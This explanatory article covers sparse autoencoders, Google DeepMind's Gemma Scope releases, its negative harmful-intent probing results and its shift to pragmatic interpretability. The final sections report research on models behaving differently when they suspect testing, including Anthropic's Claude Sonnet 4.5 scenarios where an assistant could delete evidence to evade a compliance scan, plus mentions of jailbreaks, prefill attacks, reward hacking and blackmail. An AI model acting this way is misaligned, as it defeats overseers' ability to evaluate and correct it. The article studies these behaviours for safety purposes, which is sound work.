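# Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders and its turn to pragmatic interpretability

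## How sparse autoencoders work and what Gemma Scope released

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, hoping to split it into parts a person can understand. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. In March 2025, the team reported that classifiers built on SAEs had performed worse than a simpler method on a practical safety task, and it cut back its SAE research. In December 2025, it gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and released a second, much larger set of SAEs.

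### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each list separately. Both add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at layer ℓ is, as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),

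h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones through it, so it is a natural place to look for what a model has computed so far.

In language models, most neurons (single units in a layer) respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. This makes it hard to interpret activations by reading them one number at a time. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red, but only some do.

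Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent 90% of the time. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but this does little harm if features rarely occur together. Superposition works much better in large spaces, because n dimensions have room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular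 ones grows exponentially with n.

It is less clear how far this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what to generalise from such small networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and methods like SAEs can produce readable results even without superposition. A readable SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model stores its concepts in the way the theory describes.

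If concepts do correspond to directions, two methods can exploit this with little compute and no SAE. One is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations on labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that it separated classes more easily in deeper layers. The standard criticism, which Belinkov reviews in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that probes are correlational. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. This limitation matters a lot for explaining a model, but less for a monitor that only has to raise a flag.

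Steering vectors change a model's behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) builds one by running the model on two contrasting prompts, recording the activations at one layer, and subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. Multiplying the difference by a chosen strength and adding it to the residual stream at the same layer during a new run pushes the output towards the first prompt. The method worked best at middle layers.

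Both tools require someone to decide beforehand which property to look for. An SAE needs no labels, and its main attraction is that it might reveal concepts nobody thought to search for.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call these entries latents, to keep them apart from the features that the model is supposed to contain. Writing E and D for the encoder and decoder matrices and b and c for two offsets, the whole device is

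f = JumpReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists how strongly each latent is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The dictionary has many more latents than x has entries.

Suppose a toy SAE has four latents for activations of two numbers, and the true activation is x = (1.3, 1.9). The encoder multiplies x by E and adds b, which gives one number per latent, the pre-activation. JumpReLU then sets each pre-activation below its latent's own threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

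| Latent | Pre-activation | Threshold | Strength after JumpReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only the second latent remains active. Suppose its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the decoder has no offset. The reconstruction is 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.26, 1.68). It differs from the true activation by 0.04 in the first entry and 0.22 in the second, so the squared error is 0.0016 + 0.0484 = 0.05.

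The threshold is the team's own refinement. Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative numbers and would have left three latents active here. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that weak positive pre-activations are often false alarms. A ReLU can remove them only if all the pre-activations are shifted down. Subtracting 1.0 from all four numbers would silence latents 1 and 4, but it would also cut the second latent from 2.1 to 1.1 and worsen the reconstruction. A separate threshold lets the SAE turn off weak latents without weakening the others.

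Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error. The second is the number of active latents times a constant λ, which the researchers choose. With λ = 0.01, the toy example has a loss of 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Lowering the first latent's threshold would let its 0.4 through. If that latent has the direction (0, 1), the reconstruction becomes (1.26, 2.08) and the squared error falls to 0.034. The error drops by 0.016 while the second term rises by λ, so the extra latent reduces the loss at λ = 0.01 but increases it at λ = 0.02. Every SAE makes some such tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. People want sparsity because they expect short lists of latents to be easier to interpret.

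Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead of the count, which is easier to train but also pushes down the strengths of real latents. Counting avoids this, but moving a threshold from 1.0 to 1.01 usually changes nothing for a given token, so ordinary gradient-based training gets no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss averaged over many tokens changes smoothly, because a few tokens always have pre-activations right at the threshold. They estimate the slope from tokens in a narrow window around it. The threshold rises when switching the latent off on those tokens would reduce the λ penalty by more than it would increase the reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as the two leading alternatives at the same sparsity.

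This procedure does not label the latents, so researchers guess what each one represents by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The announcement of the first release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), shows a latent that is active on words in phrases like "hit the nail on the head" and appears to track idioms. It also presents the method's underlying assumption as a hope that the best way for an SAE to do its job is to find the features the model really uses, but the loss function does not test whether this is true.

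### The 2024 release

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 and published the technical paper in August. The team trained SAEs at three sites in each layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents.

| Model | Layers | Sites | Dictionary widths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | all three | 16K and 65K; up to 1M on the residual stream at selected layers |
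| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | all three | 16K and 131K; up to 1M on the residual stream at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | residual stream | 131K |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 3 of 42 | residual stream | 16K and 131K |

Covering the two smaller models completely took 408 SAEs (68 layers, three sites, two widths). Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 including the versions at different levels of sparsity, with more than 30 million latents between them, many of which probably overlap. Each SAE was trained on activations from between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. The project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Storing the activations for up to a hundred days cost at least ten times less than running the models again to regenerate them.

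Gemma Scope covers every layer so that researchers can follow a computation from input to output, which the field calls circuit analysis. This requires latents from every stage of the model and some account of how they feed into one another. Lieberum and colleagues thought circuit analysis might be necessary to explain what happens when a model reasons step by step or picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Most earlier work had studied very small models or one layer of a larger one, and some of the biggest SAEs were for proprietary models that outsiders could not examine. Few groups outside industry could pay for a suite like Gemma Scope, whereas probes and steering vectors cost very little.

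The hoped-for uses were mostly about safety: detecting and fixing hallucinations, explaining unexpected behaviour, finding and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and eventually preventing deception by autonomous agents. In the paper, the team acknowledged that SAEs were an immature technique and listed open problems, including whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and whether they improve performance on real tasks against fair baselines. The team published its own results on the second question, for one such task, the following March.

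### How the team scored quality

Lieberum and colleagues measured sparsity as the average number of active latents per token. Their main measure of faithfulness was added language-model loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its true activations. They also used the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of one means it is no better than guessing the average.

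Unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three sites, but added loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. This is probably because a single MLP or attention output adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error there does little harm, whereas an error in the residual stream itself affects all later computation. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, perhaps because their training text was mainly English.

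Wider dictionaries scored better at any given sparsity, though it is hard to say how much that matters. A broad latent in a narrow SAE often splits into several specialised ones in a wider SAE, so extra width does not always add new concepts. In the extreme case, a dictionary could hold one latent per data point and reconstruct everything while explaining nothing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. As an example of how much an SAE can leave out, they report that when researchers put a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

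Rajamanoharan and colleagues had also asked human raters to judge whether individual latents made sense, and the raters saw little difference between the main SAE designs. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on a reliable way to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. None of the three scores measures whether the latents are useful in practice, and the team later concluded that relying on such measures had misled it.

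### Gemma Scope 2

The second release came on 19 December 2025, nine months after the team cut back its SAE research. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters for the release.

Many of the additions in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) are for studying computation that spreads over several steps. The release includes transcoders for every layer. These predict an MLP's output from its input, so they approximate what the MLP does, whereas an SAE only describes its output. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for four layers. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the MLPs of all layers together. Every tool has a counterpart for the chat version of its model,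 which is fine-tuned on conversations, while the first release had only a few chat SAEs.

The team also fixed some known faults. A new penalty removed a small group of latents that had been active on more than 10% of tokens in the first release. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret. Matryoshka training, which makes nested portions of the dictionary reconstruct activations on their own, reduces absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one already represents part of what it would cover. McDougall and colleagues repeat the 2024 statement that there is no consensus on how to measure quality.

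*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the Google DeepMind team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs but released the suite because it still hoped it would be useful to the community. The technical paper also cites a surge of work using SAEs and transcoders to trace circuits, and encouraging open research built on the first release. McDougall and colleagues were more interested in using existing SAE architectures, for instance to debug strange behaviour, than in inventing new ones. They also asked for downstream tasks on which SAEs could be compared with simple baselines.

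Outside researchers have also used these tools. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared its activations before and after. On a language-inference task, the raw activations at layer 22 barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.960 (1 means the same direction), while the similarity of the SAE latents fell to 0.557. Chopra interprets the gap as a real change in representation that is not visible in the raw activations. Some of the gap could come from the SAE's thresholds. In the toy example above, raising the fourth latent's pre-activation from 0.9 to just over 1.0 increases its strength from 0 to about 1.0, which alone lowers the similarity between the old and new lists of latents to about 0.90.

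## The test on harmful requests and the decision to cut back SAE research

By early 2025, the Google DeepMind team had put a lot of work into SAEs but had no good way to tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. In the team's March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a different kind of check. They reasoned that SAEs should already make some useful task easier if they were eventually going to help with something as hard as detecting deception. The task had to be downstream, meaning that people can state and score it without mentioning interpretability, and SAEs had to compete with a well-made version of the usual method, the baseline.

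### The hypothesis and the design

The team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. They compared a baseline linear probe on the full activation with an SAE probe, which may use only one or a few latents. They did not expect SAE probes to beat the baseline on familiar data, because SAEs learn their latents without labels.

The team did expect SAE probes to have an advantage on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data of a different kind from the training set. Suppose the harmful training prompts are longer than the harmless ones. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can easily learn to use length as well as content. If an SAE has separate latents for concepts like danger and violence, a probe restricted to a few of them is less able to learn accidental patterns. It should therefore keep working when those patterns disappear.

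Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at layer 20 of 42. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless instructions from another. To make both harder to classify, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, and placed some harmful-sounding text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. They labeled harmful requests as harmful whether or not the model refused them.

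This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. The 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples came from other datasets, including one of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The OOD set also included jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the team had kept out of training.

### What the probes scored

The team measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, two harmful and three harmless prompts can be paired in six ways, and a classifier that scores the harmful prompt higher in five of those pairs has an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

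Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set. Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on several latents were nearly perfect on in-distribution data but clearly weaker on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The post is inconsistent about how many latents this took. According to the introduction, fitting the training set took about 20, but according to the results section, five or more largely closed the gap to linear probes.

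The team had trained its original chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, and suspected that this put them at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat data closed about half the gap. Training new ones from scratch on chat data made no clear further difference.

In another experiment, the team removed the limit on the number of latents by training linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, and compared them with probes trained on the activations themselves. Using the reconstruction lowered performance by less than 0.003 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the OOD set, or 0.039 after chat fine-tuning. So the reconstruction error contained information that helps to classify unfamiliar prompts.

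This test also could not have shown a meaningful advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe already scored 0.999.

### Why the SAE probes did worse

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case a sparse probe would fail even on a perfect SAE.
- It may be a simple combination, but of concepts that the SAE has learned in a distorted form.
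- Some of the necessary concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so restricting a probe to a few latents gives no protection against them.

The team guessed that a mixture of these was to blame. Better training might fix distorted or missing concepts, but it would not help if harmful intent is inherently complicated. The losses on the full reconstruction suggest that something was missing, though they do not rule out the other explanations.

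SAEs did help the team check the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. This also helped the linear probes, which would presumably have learned the same shortcut and generalised worse. The final comparison therefore understates how much the SAEs contributed.

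### Other tests of probing, unlearning and steering

Results on a single task are weak evidence about a general-purpose tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods and then from the same five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

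They also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on eight datasets where the test data had a different distribution from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than its description.

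Anthropic researchers had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes classifiers trained to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the classifier trained on SAE features scored 0.96 and the one trained on raw activations scored 0.90. The raw-activation classifier did slightly better on prompts written by people. The researchers called the work preliminary. The SAE behind the 0.96 score was trained on a data mix that was 90% biology, which most users of a general SAE would not have.

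The Anthropic classifiers did best on synthetic data when they used each latent's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. Anthropic's baseline had used the maximum of each raw activation entry, which works poorly because single entries rarely have a clear meaning. A weak baseline may therefore explain some of SAEs' apparent advantage, though Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this on Anthropic's data. According to Smith and colleagues, the safety organisation Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

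SAEs gave mixed results on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. Setting biology-related latents to zero had no effect, so the researchers set them to a negative value whenever they became active. Doing this to 10 to 20 latents in Gemma 2 2B removed much of the tested knowledge. An existing fine-tuning method removed a similar amount and did less damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it did more damage to predictions on ordinary web text.

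The largest test of steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and tested how well each method could steer Gemma 2 models to include them in replies. A language model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency in English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The benchmark also tests how well each method detects the concepts in text.

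| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

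Choosing latents with labelled examples rather than by their descriptions raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the poor score came from bad descriptions. It did not improve steering. Linear probes were excellent at detection but even worse than SAEs at steering, so the best simple method depends on which of the two is needed.

Later work suggests that AxBench underestimated SAEs somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched Gemma Scope latents to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, SAE steering came close to LoRA's AxBench score but still scored below prompting. The comparison favors SAEs a little because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA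 might have as well. The method also selects concepts that the SAE represents well. The results show that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find a good direction for it.

It is also hard to tell which latents will steer well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between interpretability and steering scores (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation). They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by 52.52% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

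Some of the studies that influenced the team were not independent of it. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, co-wrote the probing paper, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper. AxBench came mainly from Stanford University.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called their own probing results disheartening but not enough to change course. The lack of successes elsewhere worried them more. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat baselines. Most of the clear wins the team knew of were in niche settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). In the discussion that followed, Nanda also mentioned known faults such as absorption and missing concepts.

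The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment". It would do less work on understanding and improving SAEs but keep using them as a tool, particularly for investigating puzzling model behaviour. It planned to explore how models differ from one another, how to interpret models that reason at length before answering, and how to study deception in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known property.

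The team thought that SAEs and related tools such as transcoders were unlikely to bring a major advance any time soon, and it speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. The experiments don't directly measure over-investment, which also depends on what else researchers could be doing. The team explicitly denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to focus less on the sparsity-reconstruction tradeoff and more on the faults that make SAEs fail on real tasks. It was open to returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on those faults.

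### Was it a fair test of SAEs?

The post was well received on the forum LessWrong, whose curators praised it for reporting negative results and for carefully considering how much those results should change its authors' views. Some researchers disagreed about what the results were evidence of.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He also thought that when an ordinary method does a job well, this mainly shows that the job was easier than people thought and that there is less need for interpretability of any kind. He counted linear probes as an ordinary method when people use them only to classify. Poor reconstruction and muddled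 latents, however, are evidence against SAEs in particular.

Nanda replied that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

The experiment partly supports each of them. A near-perfect linear probe suggests that the task was easy, as Marks said. But his point about sparse probes cannot explain the loss of 0.048 on the full reconstruction, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. Conmy accepted part of the broader argument and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

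Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to discard misleading ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly. They had a language model rank the latents by relevance. Removing the less relevant ones raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, which was small compared with the original drop in performance.

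One LessWrong reader objected that when the concept is known in advance, a supervised linear probe is bound to outperform an SAE probe, because an SAE loses some information and an SAE probe can learn only some of the rules available to a linear probe. The model's representation of harm might also differ slightly from the benchmark's definition, so an SAE that captured that representation perfectly would still make errors on the benchmark. The reader suggested using SAEs to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

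This explains well why linear probes do better on familiar data. It is less convincing for out-of-distribution data, where a more restricted classifier can do better because it ignores accidental patterns. In Anthropic's results, an SAE classifier won under such conditions, 0.96 to 0.90, although the SAE had seen a lot of relevant data.

### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks where someone names a concept and then tries to detect or change it. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has named. In one study they describe, led by Movva, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses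 than direct prompting or topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers can check such hypotheses directly against the headlines, so an unreliable latent does less damage than it would in a monitor.

Peng and colleagues also describe uses of SAEs to compare models and to find surprising patterns in human preference data. The question-mark discovery is a similar use of SAEs. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues likewise found a latent for academic formatting, which their classifier had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of harmlessness.

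Simpler methods can sometimes find what SAEs find. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they sampled. They later found that logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. SAEs still have some practical advantages here, because many latents already have descriptions and an SAE can reveal several separate patterns at once.

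Using SAEs to learn about a model is harder than using them to learn about a dataset, because the latents must correspond to something the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In the variant that came closest to normal SAEs overall, each latent's direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores rather than a verdict against SAEs.

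They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly what SAEs find. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly missed the rare features, which is a serious weakness in a tool for discovering the unexpected.

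## How the team now chooses and checks its research

By the end of 2025 the team attributed its slow progress on SAEs mostly to how it had measured them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, the researchers write that they made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but was never realistic, and the team did not know how useful a partial improvement would be, how low the error had to go, or what anyone could do with an SAE that reached that level. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that set off much of the interest in SAEs, the researchers felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

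The team learned more from the harmful-intent test because it could produce a result unfavorable to their work, and it did. They now think SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study will do better by building a dataset for it. They mention one partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for classifiers of personal information, though the SAE did worse on English-only data.

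### From a distant goal to a task for this month

The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well for humanity. A project starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could contribute to that aim. The researcher uses this to pick a North Star, an intermediate goal that would leave the world better prepared for AGI. North Stars usually concern future models, which nobody can experiment on yet, so the researcher also needs a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. If success on the proxy task wouldn't make the researcher believe the North Star had come closer, they need a different proxy.

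One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The theory of change is that developers need to measure how well-behaved future models are, so the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. For a proxy task, the researcher finds a current model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and tries to suppress the change.

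The team chooses its methods last, following a rule of "method minimalism". Researchers first try methods that take little effort: prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They also use prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team recommends spending a few days on these methods before trying anything elaborate. It advises developing a new method only if the standard ones fail, starting from what went wrong with them and keeping them as baselines.

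The rule allows complicated methods, and what counts as simple depends on which tools a group already has. A group that has trained cross-layer transcoders for its model can treat them as a standard tool. But Google DeepMind sees a bias among interpretability researchers, including its own, towards intellectually satisfying techniques, and on very large models every extra component slows the work down and can introduce bugs.

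The team calls a project that follows these steps in order a focused project. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang carried out one under the team's supervision. It dealt with misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove from training data, such as hints that the model is in training. Their proxy task was to fine-tune a model on data in which every example carried such a cue, and to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning worked.

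### Exploratory projects

The other kind of project starts from curiosity, without a proxy task. The researcher works in what the team calls a robustly useful setting, which resembles future systems in important ways and looks promising from several angles. Examples include real cases of deception or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Tiny language models and most model organisms don't qualify, because researchers can too easily end up studying a quirk that won't generalise.

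The researcher sets a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it admits is aggressive, and suggests stepping back every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a proxy task that would validate the findings. One extension is acceptable, but if no task has turned up by the end of it, the project should stop.

The task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, but it should not rely purely on interpretability concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks a latent represents evaluation awareness. Showing that the latent has causal effects, and that the texts that activate it appear to fit this interpretation, is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a steering vector made from test-related prompts changed how often the model blackmails someone.

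Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's study of reasoning models, also supervised by the team, followed this pattern. They compared the token predictions of a base model and its reasoning-trained version, and found that these differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When forced to write "Wait", the base model was fairly good at going back over its work. They hypothesized that reasoning training mostly teaches a model *when* to do things it can already do. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They devised this test only after forming the hypothesis, which the team considers fine.

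In this procedure, the team assumes that research should pay off within about ten years and puts particular weight on the next two to five. Someone confident that AGI is much further off has less reason to hurry, though the team would still recommend frequent feedback.

### Mechanistic or interpretability

The team acknowledges that much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability in the field's usual sense. The team used to limit itself to work that both studied models' internals and aimed at understanding. It now includes work that does either or both, which covers three of the four cells in this table.

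| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Uses the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", e.g. steering and monitoring with probes |
| **Treats the model as a black box** | Black-box interpretability, e.g. reading the chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The two cases the team relies on most are both outside the top-left cell. One used steering to control a model, and the other needed no access to model internals.

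### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran it through scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior. In one, an AI assistant learns that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports no misaligned actions on 100 such prompts, against about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. But more than 80% of the time, the new model also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so the improvement might reflect better behavior or only a better ability to recognize tests.

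Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the final model with an earlier snapshot from training. Several of the SAE latents whose activity had risen most on these tests were for fake, fictional or machine-generated content. The researchers then picked fourteen directions that might carry evaluation awareness and steered the model away from them. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

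| Test | Remarks about being tested, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In Google DeepMind's account, the alignment tests broke and interpretability researchers partly repaired them, revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That was the highest rate across fourteen directions on one of three tests. Most directions gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. Anthropic itself concluded, more mildly, that the model's good behaviour depended partly on its awareness of being evaluated, but that the model had also really improved.

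Both companies also acknowledge a confounder. If a steering vector is half "this is a test" and half "behave ethically", subtracting it would remove both. The model would then misbehave even if suspecting a test had never affected its behavior, and the steering itself would have caused the 8%.

Anthropic steered with ten random SAE latents as a control and saw no misaligned actions, so steering strongly in an arbitrary direction is not enough to cause them. This does not rule out the confounder, because a random latent is also unlikely to contain much about ethics. The control also matched the strength of the other SAE latents but not that of the prompt-pair vectors, which varied. A better argument against the confounder is that the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour. There is also some evidence from unsteered runs of an earlier snapshot, where the activity of the suspicious-content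 latents predicted, weakly but better than chance, which runs would go wrong. Anthropic could not definitively rule out the confounder, but Google DeepMind doubts that it explains the result.

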